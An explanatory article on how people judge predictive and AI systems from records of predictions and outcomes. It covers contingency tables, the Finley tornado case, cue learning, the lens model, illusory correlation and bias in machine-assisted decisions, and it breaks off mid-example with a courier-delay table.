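# How people learn to judge the performance of automated predictive systems from outcome data

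## What outcome data can show about a predictive system

A predictive system is any automated procedure that predicts an outcome for a case, such as a bank's scoring formula or a language model that estimates whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. People who work with such a system, or are responsible for it, often compare its predictions with what happened later to decide how far to rely on it. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since at least the 1960s, usually with invented medicines and patients instead of software, and more recent experiments use algorithms and AI models. People are fairly good at spotting a relationship that exists but rather bad at noticing when there is none. Working out exactly what a record of predictions and outcomes can show is mostly a matter of counting.

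A lender might run a predictive system on 100 borrowers. Each borrower has a profile, the set of values that describes one case: income, loan size and payments missed in the past year. Each of these is a cue, a piece of information that may help to predict the outcome. The system uses the profile to produce either a warning, which is a prediction that the borrower will default, or no warning. A year later, the lender knows that 20 of the 100 borrowers defaulted, so the base rate, the share who defaulted, is 20%. The outcome data are 100 records, each with a profile, a prediction and an outcome.

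A person can learn two things from those lines: which cues are associated with default, by comparing the profiles with the outcomes, and how well the system predicts, by comparing the predictions with the outcomes. It is possible to learn either one without the other. A loan officer may notice that missed payments precede most defaults and have no idea how often the system's warnings come true, while an auditor can count the system's mistakes without opening a profile. The loan officer can question a particular warning before its outcome is known, whereas the auditor can only say how much trust the system's warnings deserve in general. How people learn cues from profiles is a large subject of its own, so the discussion below covers the auditor's comparison.

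### The prediction-by-outcome table

The prediction and the outcome each have two possible values, so every borrower falls into one of four cells. The letters follow the convention in research on contingency learning, the study of how people learn that two events are related.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A: 15 (hits) | B: 15 (false alarms) | 30 |
| No warning | C: 5 (misses) | D: 65 (correct all-clears) | 70 |
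| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Several familiar measures come straight out of these four numbers:

- Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, is (A + D) / 100, or 80%.
- The share of warnings that are right is A / (A + B), or 50%.
- The share of defaults that the system caught is A / (A + C), or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of good borrowers who got a warning anyway, is B / (B + D), or 18.75%.

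People easily mix up the 50% and the 75% because both have the same numerator. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review of 32 such measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) separate them by their direction in time. The 50% runs forward from the warning to the outcome, while the 75% runs back from the outcome to the warning. A loan officer who has just received a warning needs the 50%, because nobody yet knows which borrowers belong to the group that the 75% describes.

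None of these figures yet compares what follows a warning with what follows its absence. That comparison is the contingency, which Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau (2020), in *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, define as the extent to which one event is likely given the presence or absence of another. The usual index is ΔP ("delta P"), and Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, write it in terms of the cells:

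ΔP = A / (A + B) − C / (C + D)

For the lender, ΔP is 15/30 − 5/70, or about 0.43. ΔP runs from −1 to 1. At zero, borrowers default as often without a warning as with one, so the warnings carry no information. Most of the psychological experiments use a treatment instead of a warning, and ΔP then serves as an estimate of whether the treatment causes recovery. These experiments are relevant to predictive systems because the arithmetic and the person's task are the same in both cases, even though nobody supposes that a warning causes a default.

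### Why no single figure is enough

Suppose the lender replaces the system with a rule that never warns about anyone. The rule is right about the 80 borrowers who repay and wrong about the 20 who default, so its accuracy is 80%, the same as the system's.

When 20% of loans default, any system with as many hits as false alarms is 80% accurate. A system that never warns has none of either. Among 100 loans, another system could have 15 of each, and a third could have 20 of each and so catch every default. A lender who is told only that a system is 80% accurate therefore cannot tell whether it catches all defaults or none.

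The same puzzle started a dispute among weather forecasters in the 1880s. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States, 96.6% of which were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2% by predicting "no tornado" every time. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, later argued that Finley's mistake was to average two very different kinds of prediction together, so that his 2,680 correct predictions of "no tornado" dominated the average. Finley made his forecasts by hand from weather maps, but the correct forecasts of an automated system are counted in the same way.

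The medical model ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women. If an estimate of 10% or more counts as a warning, the model produced 414 hits, 164 false alarms, 20 misses and 296 correct all-clears. The table below compares the three records.

| | Borrowers | Finley's tornadoes | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 1.8% | 49% |
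| Accuracy | 80% | 96.6% | 79% |
| Accuracy of never warning | 80% | 98.2% | 51% |
| Warnings that are right | 50% | 28% | 72% |
| Outcomes caught | 75% | 55% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 18.75% | 2.6% | 36% |
| ΔP | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

Finley ranks first on accuracy by a wide margin, and the other two tie. ADNEX ranks first on ΔP, followed by the lender's system and then Finley, but ADNEX ranks last on false-alarm rate. Accuracy can even fall when a model improves. ADNEX's probabilities were on average too low for these patients, and when Van Calster and colleagues corrected them, accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. More women were now above the threshold, so the model detected more malignancies but also produced more false alarms.

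Finley's critics produced many alternative single-number scores. Gilbert worked out how many hits a forecaster would get by luck and removed them from the score, which left Finley with 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false-alarm rate from the share of tornadoes caught and got 0.52. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather-research body, also reports a 36% improvement over chance and an odds ratio of about 45. All of these come from the same four cells. Such numbers are easy to misinterpret. The Australian page describes the 45 as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm, but those odds were 28 to 72. The 45 is the odds of a tornado after a warning divided by the odds of one without a warning.

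Even a perfect summary of the errors leaves out what they cost. Suppose the lender loses one unit of profit by refusing a borrower who would have repaid, and *k* units by lending to one who defaults. Acting on the system's warnings then costs 15 + 5*k* units, while lending to everyone costs 20*k* and refusing everyone costs 80. The system is better than lending to everyone when *k* is above 1, and better than refusing everyone when *k* is below 13. A lender who loses 20 units on every default would therefore do better to refuse everyone, which the table above does not show.

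People who agree on every count may disagree about *k*. The 10% threshold for ADNEX amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations per malignancy at the lowest threshold and one and a half at the highest. General William B. Hazen ended Finley's tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to *Our Stories*, a history page of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

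### Case-by-case feedback and summary figures

In practice, a person may never see the four cells in a table. With case-by-case feedback, the loan officer sees one borrower's profile and prediction, later learns how the loan ended, and moves on to the next borrower. With summary figures, the officer gets totals or percentages for the whole batch.

People who see outcomes one case at a time have to rely on memory to judge a system. In *Causal illusions in the classroom*, Double, Chow and colleagues (2020) showed participants 30 students one after another, some of whom had supposedly learned by a new teaching method, and asked at the end how well the method worked. They point out that a correct answer depends on accurately remembering how students did both with the method and without it. The loan officer, similarly, must keep four running tallies. The largest counts the least interesting cases,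 borrowers who received no warning and repaid. The officer must then divide within each row and compare the two results. An officer who remembers only that the system predicted fifteen of the defaults has the count for cell A but lacks the other three.

Summary figures spare people from having to remember each case, but people still have to make the right comparison. Barreiro and colleagues tested how much the layout matters by showing participants data on 32 headache patients, 24 of whom took a substance. Eighteen of the 24 recovered, as did 6 of the 8 who took nothing. The recovery rate was 75% in both groups, so ΔP was zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw the patients one at a time rated the substance's effectiveness at 59 on average. Those who saw a table of numbers rated it at 54, a difference that chance could explain. The average rating fell to 45 with a table that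 had faces in its cells, and to 40 with a frequency tree, which splits the patients first by treatment and then by recovery.

The numerical table did worse there than expected from several earlier studies, reviewed by Barreiro and colleagues, in which people judged more accurately from a table than from a sequence of cases. The most likely explanation is how people use the numbers. In a further study, the researchers showed 390 people some version of the table and asked them how they had reached their ratings. Of those whose answers fitted a category, 34% said they had looked only at patients who took the substance, and their average rating was 72. The 45% who said they had compared recovery proportions between the two groups gave an average rating of 24. Printing the row totals in the table made no difference, but in a third experiment the tree led more people to compare proportions. These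 are people's own accounts, given after the rating, and every participant judged the same set of numbers, so the exact figures may not carry over to other records.

Advice about what to compare also seems to work better when people see the data as a summary. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) explained to some participants why a drug trial needs an untreated group. When participants saw 40 patients one by one, in an order the experimenters controlled, the explanation had at best a marginal effect on ratings of a useless drug. When participants saw the totals for 40 patients on one screen, a fuller explanation with worked examples clearly lowered the ratings, though not to zero where most patients recovered. The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because one used students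 and the other used paid online workers.

Summaries also leave things out. A summary contains only the figures someone chose to include, which may be just a single accuracy figure. It also omits the individual profiles. If all five of the lender's misses involved self-employed applicants, an attentive officer who followed the cases might notice the pattern, but it would not appear in the totals.

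People need some kind of feedback to tell an accurate system from an inaccurate one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant in five separate conversations. Some assistants argued for the correct answer throughout the early conversations, and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without the answers, they could not tell the two apart from the conversations alone, and they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

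### What a sound judgment needs

To judge a predictive system, a person first needs the counts in all four cells of the table of predictions and outcomes, or figures from which to calculate them. For the lender, it would be enough to know the number of borrowers, the base rate, the number of warnings and the share of warnings that are right.

Each cell also needs enough cases. Five conversations were enough in the experiment by Jones and colleagues because one assistant was always right and the other always wrong. Real systems differ by less. Telling an 80% accurate system from a 70% accurate one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 300 cases from each, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With the lender's 100 borrowers, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 71% to 87%. The share of defaults caught is much less certain because it depends on only 20 people.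 Catching 15 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 53% to 89%. Readers can't judge this uncertainty from a percentage reported without its count. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, some participants learned that an AI had picked out the real person in one of five sets, "equal to a 20% accuracy rate". The experiment also used rates of 40% and 60%. A guesser who is right 40% of the time in the long run could easily produce any of these rates by chance, since they would get one or none out of five about a third of the time, and three or more about as often.

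Outcome data from one population may not show how well a system will perform in another, however many cases there are. If the lender takes its system to a safer market, where 20 borrowers in 400 default, and it still catches 75% of defaults and raises false alarms about 18.75% of good borrowers, its accuracy hardly changes, at 81%. But there are about 71 false alarms for the same 15 hits, so only 17% of warnings are right, down from 50%. The two rates may well change too. The developers of ADNEX built it on patients from 1999 to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on women recruited between 2015 and 2019 and found 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. They therefore emphasise testing a model on people from the population where doctors might use it.

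Finally, the outcomes have to be recorded, and they have to be the ones that would have occurred without the prediction. Finley admitted that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover their districts and that the reports were incomplete, so if nobody reported a tornado, a hit could be counted as a false alarm, or a miss as a correct all-clear. A lender that acts on its warnings has a worse problem. If it refuses the 30 borrowers the system flags, the top row of its table stays empty, because it never finds out which 15 of them would have repaid.

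## Learning from profiles which cues predict the outcome

Unlike the auditor, a loan officer who has to act on today's warning usually opens the applicant's profile. The officer forms an opinion of the applicant from the income and missed payments, and finds the warning more convincing if it matches that opinion. This check is only as good as the officer's knowledge of which cues predict the outcome. People can learn this from outcome data, but they learn some kinds of cue far more easily than others, and they start with expectations that may persist despite the data.

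### Learning by prediction and feedback

Psychologists study this with multiple-cue probability learning tasks, in which people learn from feedback to predict an outcome from several imperfect cues. *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement* (Rolison, 2009) describes a typical version. A participant sees a job applicant's scores on four personality tests and predicts how suitable the applicant is for the job. The screen then shows the applicant's actual suitability. After 80 applicants, the feedback stops and the participant judges 40 more. The experimenter correlates these 40 judgments with the correct values, so a participant who has learned nothing scores around zero. Finally, the participant rates each test as a positive predictor, a negative predictor or irrelevant.

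The experimenter decides in advance which cues predict the outcome. In Rolison's tasks, two of the tests did and two did not. A computer generated the feedback by adding the relevant scores for positive cues, subtracting those for negative cues, and then adding enough random noise to account for a quarter of the variance. Two applicants with identical scores could therefore have different outcomes, as two borrowers with identical profiles can. Even the predictions of someone who knew the formula would have correlated with the feedback at only 0.87, the square root of 0.75.

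Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, credits Jan Smedslund with the first experiment using several cues, in 1955. Smedslund concluded that people learned slowly and inefficiently. Some later results were more encouraging. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 cases with three cues. The best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the participants' judgments implied weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Their weights were in the right order after 40 cases, although they were a little too equal.

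People seem to take longer to replace what they have learned than to learn it. The same researchers had 29 nurses make predictions from three cues weighted two thirds, one third and zero, and reversed the weights after 100 cases. The nurses had ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 cases. After the reversal, they did not rank them correctly until the third block of 20.

### The lens model

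A correlation of 0.73 between a person's judgments and the outcomes does not show why the judgments are not more accurate. The person may misunderstand how the cues relate to the outcome, or may understand this but apply it inconsistently, or some outcomes may be impossible to predict from those cues. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates these possibilities. It places the cues in the middle, like a lens, between the outcome and the person's judgment.

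The researcher fits two regressions to the same cases. One predicts the outcomes from the cues, and the other predicts the person's judgments from the cues. In the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, the lens model equation is

r<sub>a</sub> = G · R<sub>e</sub> · R<sub>s</sub> + C · √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) · √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

- r<sub>a</sub> is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
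- R<sub>e</sub> is the predictability of the task, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes.
- R<sub>s</sub> is consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the person's judgments. It is low for an officer who judges the same profile differently on Monday and Friday.
- G is knowledge of the cues, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 if the person weights the cues in the right proportions.
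- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the person has noticed something real that a weighted sum of these cues misses, such as a telling combination of cues or an evasive answer at the interview.

In the 1965 data, R<sub>e</sub> was 0.83 and R<sub>s</sub> was about 0.90. The participants' judgments correlated at about 0.85 with ideal judgments, which implies a G of roughly 0.94. The product of G, R<sub>e</sub> and R<sub>s</sub> is 0.70, close to the 0.73 that participants achieved. The small difference could come from C or from averaging over people. These participants understood the cues almost perfectly, and most of their errors came from noise in the task.

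The equation also helps to distinguish three reasons why an officer might disagree with a predictive system. Sometimes the officer is inconsistent in using the cues, which a scoring formula never is. Sometimes the officer weights the cues differently from the formula, in which case either could be right. And sometimes the officer knows something the formula cannot use. The officer has a particularly good reason to override the system in this third case, when C is high. But all three kinds of disagreement probably feel much the same to the officer.

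Outcomes are a rather poor source of information about the weights. In another experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, Todd and Hammond (1965) had 72 undergraduates estimate a number from three features of a drawn circle. Comparing their use of each cue with the cue's real value helped participants more than seeing the right answer after every case. Giving them the right answers as well did not help further.

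### How one cue can block another

The best-known account of what feedback does to a learner is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. Each cue has a strength V, which starts at zero. After every case, each cue that was present changes in strength by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the outcome, 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The sum of the strengths of all the cues present, ΣV, is what the learner expected, so the term in brackets is the learner's surprise. The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1 and set the speed of learning, with α depending on how noticeable the cue is and β on the outcome.

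Suppose that αβ is 0.3 and a new loan officer sees ten defaulters whose only bad sign is missed payments. The strength of missed payments rises from 0 to 0.30, then to 0.51, and reaches 0.97 after the tenth. The bank then starts to record credit-card balances, and every later defaulter has both missed payments and a high balance. The officer already expects these people to default, so only 0.03 of surprise is left for the two cues to share. The strength of a high balance never rises above about 0.014, however many such borrowers follow. If the officer had seen both cues together from the start, each would have ended at 0.5.

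This effect is called blocking. *Cue competition in mental state inference* (Mata, Vaz and Palma, 2021), which studied blocking in people learning to infer someone's mental state from behaviour, describes it as one of the most robust effects of competition between cues.

The officer's judgment is understandable, because missed payments already identified all of those borrowers and a high balance added no information about them. But the officer also has no evidence that a high balance is harmless. If the system later warns about an applicant with a high balance and no missed payments, this officer will see no basis for the warning, while a colleague who learned the two cues together may find it sensible.

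### Remembering similar cases

A learner who follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule stores one weight for each cue and doesn't need to remember individual borrowers. According to exemplar theories, people instead judge a new case by recalling similar earlier cases and their outcomes. *Exemplar effects in categorization and multiple-cue judgment* (2003) points out that research on categorization has stressed remembered cases, while research on multiple-cue judgment has stressed weights, even though the two tasks are similar.

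The two methods work differently when the meaning of one cue depends on another. Suppose that borrowers default only if they have missed payments and have no guarantor, a person who has promised to pay in their place. A record of 100 loans might look like this:

| Missed payments | Guarantor | Borrowers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40 | All defaulted |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | All repaid |
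| No | Yes | 10 | All repaid |
| No | No | 40 | All repaid |

An officer who remembers cases can judge an applicant who has both missed payments and a guarantor by recalling the ten earlier applicants who had both. An officer who learns strengths has to give the guarantor a negative strength. If this officer went through the record many times, adjusting the strengths slightly each time, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would settle at about 0.89 for missed payments and −0.44 for a guarantor. An applicant with both would then score about 0.44, below one half, so the officer would rightly expect repayment. Either method can succeed if the officer has met enough of these borrowers and paid attention to the guarantors.

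The number of cases needed depends on the learning method. In *Learning in Multiple-cue Judgment Tasks*, von Helversen and Rieskamp compared several methods in a computer simulation with five yes-or-no cues. One method, much like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, adjusted a weight for each cue after every error. It predicted new cases well after 20 training cases. Two methods based on similarity did worse with fewer than 50 cases and caught up after 150 or more, even when the cues' effects multiplied instead of adding up. People may learn differently from these simulated methods. The paper also reviews earlier experiments, which suggest that people add up weighted cues when the task allows it, and rely on similar cases when the task is not additive and they do not know whether each cue raises or lowers the outcome.

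People can also misremember the cases they learn from. In *Learning and memory for personality prototypes*, 116 undergraduates in three studies learned to sort descriptions of 60 people very accurately into members and non-members of a group. Yet in the first study they overestimated how often the non-members had shown traits typical of members, and in the second their memory of individuals was biased towards what they had learned about the group. An officer who recalls similar borrowers may likewise misremember some of their characteristics.

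### Prior belief and cue polarity

The guarantor is a negative cue, because having one makes default less likely. Psychologists call the direction of a cue its polarity, and it greatly affects how well people learn.

*Prior belief and polarity in multicue learning* (Evans, Clibbens and Harris, 2005) reports the experiments that bear most directly on both polarity and belief. Participants saw profiles of personality-test results and predicted how well each person would perform in certain occupations. During training, they received feedback after every prediction. According to Rolison, they trained on 80 profiles and then judged 40 without feedback. Only some of the tests were relevant, participants were not told whether a high score on those tests predicted better or worse performance, and the feedback contained 25% random noise. People already have beliefs about which traits suit which occupations,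 for example that outgoing people make good salespeople. Evans and colleagues had measured these stereotypes in a separate study, so they knew which tests would agree with people's beliefs.

In Experiment 1, the irrelevant tests showed no effect of prior belief. In Experiment 2, which looked at the relevant tests, participants learned to use a test better when its real effect agreed with the stereotype than when it contradicted it. In both experiments, participants learned positive predictors much more easily than negative ones.

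Belief may have interfered in one experiment and not in the other because the beliefs differed in how far they had to move. Someone who believes that an irrelevant test is a positive predictor has to reduce its weight to zero. If the test is really a negative predictor, the person has to reduce the weight to zero and then move it as far again below zero, with only 80 noisy cases to learn from. This explanation is a guess based on the logic of error correction, and Experiment 1 may also have missed a small effect. If it is right, outcome data are least effective at correcting beliefs with the wrong sign, which do the most harm.

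The difficulty with negative cues is harder to explain. A learner who starts with every weight at zero and adjusts the weights after each error should learn positive and negative cues equally fast, and Rolison makes the same point about a simple neural network. People must therefore favour positive cues from the start. Berndt Brehmer proposed in the 1970s that people test one hypothesis after another, beginning with the idea that the outcome rises with the cue, and consider the opposite only when that fails. On this view, the preference for positive cues is a very general prior belief. Rolison supports the proposal with Brehmer's findings that people think of more examples of positive relationships than of negative ones, and that extra noise harms the learning of negative cues but not of positive ones. Noise makes it harder to tell that the first hypothesis has failed.

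Rolison's eight experiments suggest that people need deliberate reasoning to learn negative cues but not positive ones. Rolison, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Dual-processes in learning and judgment*, also report that automatic processes help people learn positive cues. If so, a busy or distracted officer should have more trouble learning negative cues than positive cues.

Some evidence suggests that the asymmetry depends on the outcome. In most experiments the outcome either happens or does not, so a cue that makes it less likely is followed by no visible event. Castiello, FitzGerald and colleagues used an outcome that could move in either direction, so that both kinds of cue led to a visible event. In three experiments with 133 participants, people's ratings showed symmetrical learning about cues that raised the outcome and cues that lowered it. A loan default, however, either happens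 or does not, so when a guarantor prevents one, the officer sees a repaid loan like any other.

A cue's polarity also depends partly on how it is recorded. A bank can record how many years an applicant has been in the same job, which is a negative cue for default, or whether the applicant has recently changed jobs, which is a positive one. The two cues contain much of the same information, but a loan officer would presumably find the second easier to learn.

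People's accounts of what they have learned may not help much in finding such gaps. Rolison describes experiments by Evans and his colleagues in which participants who trained on the harder tasks judged new profiles clearly better than chance but were very poor at saying which cues were relevant. An officer might therefore be right to dispute a warning but unable to explain why.

### Relationships that are not in the data

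Evans and colleagues found no sign that stereotypes make people use an irrelevant cue. Older research found that people readily see relationships where there are none, a phenomenon called illusory correlation. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) describe the classic demonstration in *Illusory Correlation*.

In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinical psychologists about the Draw-a-Person test, in which a clinician judges a patient's personality from the human figures the patient draws. Of the clinicians, 91% said that unusual eyes were a sign of suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head was a sign of intelligence. Many studies had already found that these signs did not indicate the traits. The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each labelled with two symptoms of the person who had supposedly drawn it, such as being suspicious of other people. They had paired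 the symptoms with the drawings so that no feature was associated with any symptom. When asked which features went with which symptoms, the students reported the same relationships as the clinicians.

Training does not seem to stop people from seeing relationships that are absent from the data. In 1976, Dowling and Graham ran a similar study with the scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and ten descriptions of behaviour. No description occurred more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates saw a relationship for six of the ten descriptions, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine, presumably because the course had led them to expect more relationships.

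Fear, like theory, can make people overestimate how often a cue and an outcome occur together. Tomarken, Mineka and Cook (1989) showed women slides of snakes or spiders among slides of flowers and mushrooms, and followed each slide with a shock, a tone or nothing. All three outcomes were equally common after each kind of slide. The women who were very afraid of the animals overestimated how often the shock had followed slides of those animals.

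One difference between the tasks may help explain why these results seem to conflict with the first experiment by Evans and colleagues. The Chapmans' students looked at the drawings without predicting anything, so a false belief never led them into an error. Participants who predicted job performance from an irrelevant test saw their predictions go wrong. An officer who reads through old files is like the Chapmans' students, while one who writes down a prediction before looking up each outcome is more like the participants who predicted job performance.

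Lauren Alloy and Naomi Tabachnik proposed a more general answer in a 1984 review, *Assessment of covariation by humans and animals*. They argued that people's judgments depend jointly on how strong their expectations are and how clear the data are. When people have no particular expectation and the data are clear, they judge fairly accurately. When the data are thin or ambiguous, they rely on their expectations. When strong evidence contradicts strong expectations, their judgments usually still lean towards what they expected. The Chapmans' data were very ambiguous because a drawing has dozens of features that a student could attend to.

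Expectations may come from earlier data rather than culture. *Stereotype formation*, by Le Pelley, Reimers and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people's attitudes to social groups depended on whether the groups had previously been useful for predicting something neutral. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, which encouraged participants to reason about the task. The results fit an account in which people pay more attention to cues that have been informative before, whether or not they are informative now.

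### When seeing a relationship is reasonable

Some illusory correlations arise without any prior belief about the groups. In a 1976 experiment by Hamilton and Gifford, participants read 26 statements about members of one invented group and 13 about members of another. Eight of the 26 statements and 4 of the 13 described bad behaviour, so the rate was 31% in both groups. Participants' answers nevertheless implied a rate of 34% for the larger group and 44% for the smaller one.

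Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, argues that this is the right direction in which to err. Participants had to draw a conclusion about the groups and not merely about the statements, and the rate in a sample is not the best estimate of the rate in the population behind it. If someone sees two members of a group and neither behaves badly, it would be silly to conclude that no member ever does. Costello's argument relies on Laplace's Rule of Succession. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the data arrive, and the event occurs K times in N cases, the best estimate is

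P = (K + 1) / (N + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the sample, one with the event and one without. Costello checks it with a simulation that picks a rate at random and draws a sample at that rate, 10,000 times. Among samples of four with one event, the average of the rates that produced them is 33%, not 25%. Among samples of sixteen with four events, it is 28%. The imaginary cases move every estimate towards 50%, and small samples move more. A rare event will therefore seem more common in the group with fewer cases.

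For Hamilton and Gifford's groups, however, the formula gives 32% (9/28) and 33% (5/15), a difference of about one percentage point, while the participants' answers differed by ten. The formula accounts for the direction of the error but for little of its size. Costello's full model adds random noise to the reasoning process in order to explain people's actual judgments.

The argument also assumes that all rates were equally likely at the start. A lender usually has reason to think otherwise. Suppose that 20% of its past borrowers have defaulted, and that it now sees 8 defaults among 26 employed borrowers and 4 among 13 self-employed ones. It should adjust both rates towards 20%, and adjust the rate from the smaller sample more. The self-employed then look slightly safer than the employed, which is the opposite of what Hamilton and Gifford's participants would have concluded.

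A competing explanation does not involve estimating rates. In *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation*, Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues attribute the effect to attention. They propose that people first learn what is typical of the larger group, and that this affects which features they then associate with the smaller one.

Costello's argument does not justify the judgments of the Chapmans' students in the same way. Costello accepts that their kind of illusory correlation starts from expectations, and notes that these may be reasonable to begin with. But people's expectations affect how they read the data even when researchers tell them to set prior knowledge aside, and people who see in a record only what they expect have not tested their expectations against it.

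### From misjudged cues to a misjudged system

The record of missed payments and guarantors shows how missing a cue could distort someone's view of a system. Suppose an officer has learned that missed payments lead to default but has never noticed the guarantors. The guarantors are easy to miss because they are a negative cue and the officer's rule works for 80% of borrowers with missed payments, so the officer can put the ten who repaid down to luck.

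Now the bank introduces a system that uses both cues and is right about every borrower. It gives no warning for an applicant who has a guarantor but also a record of missed payments, and the officer thinks this is an obvious miss. The officer would never question another system, which warns about everyone with missed payments.

| | Real accuracy | Agreement with the officer |
|---|---|---|
| System that uses both cues | 100% | 90% |
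| System that uses only missed payments | 90% | 100% |

If the officer takes agreement as a sign of accuracy, the worse system will seem more accurate. The officer will also mark the better system down for exactly those borrowers it judges better than the officer does.

An officer who waits for the outcomes and counts them would not make this mistake, because all ten disputed borrowers repay. But loans take years to end, so officers have to form a view of a new system long before the outcomes arrive. When they do arrive, an officer used to noisy data can attribute the ten repayments to chance, as before.

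The claim that people rate systems in this way is an inference from the research on cues. Evans and colleagues measured how people used the cues but did not ask anyone to rate a system's accuracy. Two other studies make the inference more plausible.

*Integrating Advice and Experience* (Collins, Percy and colleagues, 2011) found that when people have only advice to go on, they learn how reliable each source is much as they learn about ordinary cues. A system's warning is a sort of advice. But an officer also has the profile, and has to work out how much of each correct prediction to credit to the system and how much to the missed payments visible in the profile.

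The other study shows that some people do use agreement between advisers when they have no outcomes. In *Low Dimensional Representations in Multi-Cue Judgment* (Zhao, Bhatia and Davis-Stober, 2017), participants predicted stock prices from the forecasts of four advisers. They first learned how the advisers' forecasts were related. One adviser's forecasts correlated at 0.6 with those of each of the other three, whose forecasts were almost unrelated to one another. Participants never saw a real price, so they had no evidence that any adviser was better than the rest. Of 44 participants, 23 were best described as weighting all four advisers equally, 10 seemed to give extra weight to the adviser who agreed with the others, and 8 seemed to follow that adviser alone. In a second experiment, some participants had four advisers who all agreed with each other to the same extent, and none of these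 participants followed a single adviser.

Zhao and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to the adviser in the middle is mathematically the best policy for someone who knows how the advisers relate to each other but nothing about their accuracy. The habit is therefore reasonable at first. It becomes a problem when the officer keeps it after outcomes are available, or gives a system extra weight for agreeing with the officer's own incomplete idea of the cues.

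### Machine advice and biased beliefs about groups

A system's predictions can also change what a person believes about the cues, depending on what the predictions distinguish between. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, analyze this for a person who is mistaken about the difference between two groups.

Imagine an examiner who thinks that women score 10 points lower than men on a maths test, when in fact they score 2 points higher. A system that ignores gender supplies one average for everybody. If this average is higher than the examiner expected, the examiner raises the estimates for men and women by the same amount, and the imagined 10-point gap remains. If the system supplies a separate average for each gender, the examiner updates each estimate separately. In the simplest version of the model by Gillis and colleagues, where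 the examiner is equally unsure about both groups and updates as probability theory requires, the expected gap becomes

(1 − w) · (believed gap) + w · (real gap)

where w is the weight that the examiner gives to the data, which rises towards 1 as the system learns from more cases. With w at 0.75, the gap shrinks from −10 points to −1. Leaving gender out of a system is a common way to make its own predictions treat the groups alike. When a person makes the final decision, it can leave the person's bias exactly as it was.

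Gillis and colleagues tested this with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 estimates. Each participant saw up to twelve profiles giving the gender, age and education of people who had taken a six-question maths test, and was paid for accurate estimates of their scores. Participants also received an average score from earlier test-takers, which served as the machine's prediction. Some received the average for everyone, and others the average for people in the same age range as the person in the profile, or with the same age range and education. For each of these three averages, half of the conditions averaged the scores of men and women together, and half averaged only the scores of people of the same gender as the person in the profile.

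Women had done better than men on the test. Participants who received combined averages for men and women estimated on the whole that the men had done better. Among participants who received separate averages, estimates for men and women did not differ detectably. Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the direction matches their model's prediction.

But the participants' mistake was less simple than the one in the model. The figures above are weighted to match the real mixture of test-takers, in which fewer women than men had a four-year degree. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women of the same age and education, participants with the mixed averages rated them about equally. They did not seem to think that a woman was worse at maths than a man with the same profile. They had misunderstood how age and education related to the scores of women and men. As with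 missed payments and guarantors, the meaning of one cue depended on another. For people with otherwise similar profiles, the separate averages widened the gap between the estimates in favour of the women, and brought the estimates for women closer to their real scores.

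## How frequent warnings and frequent outcomes make a useless system look accurate

Misunderstood cues don't affect an auditor who only counts predictions and outcomes, but the counts can also be misleading. A system whose warnings are unrelated to the outcome may still be right most of the time.

Suppose a courier firm has a system that warns which parcels will arrive late. During a strike, 80 out of 100 parcels are late, and the system warns about 80 of the 100, effectively at random.

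| | Late | On time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A: 64 | B: 16 | 80 |
| No warning | C: 16 | D: 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

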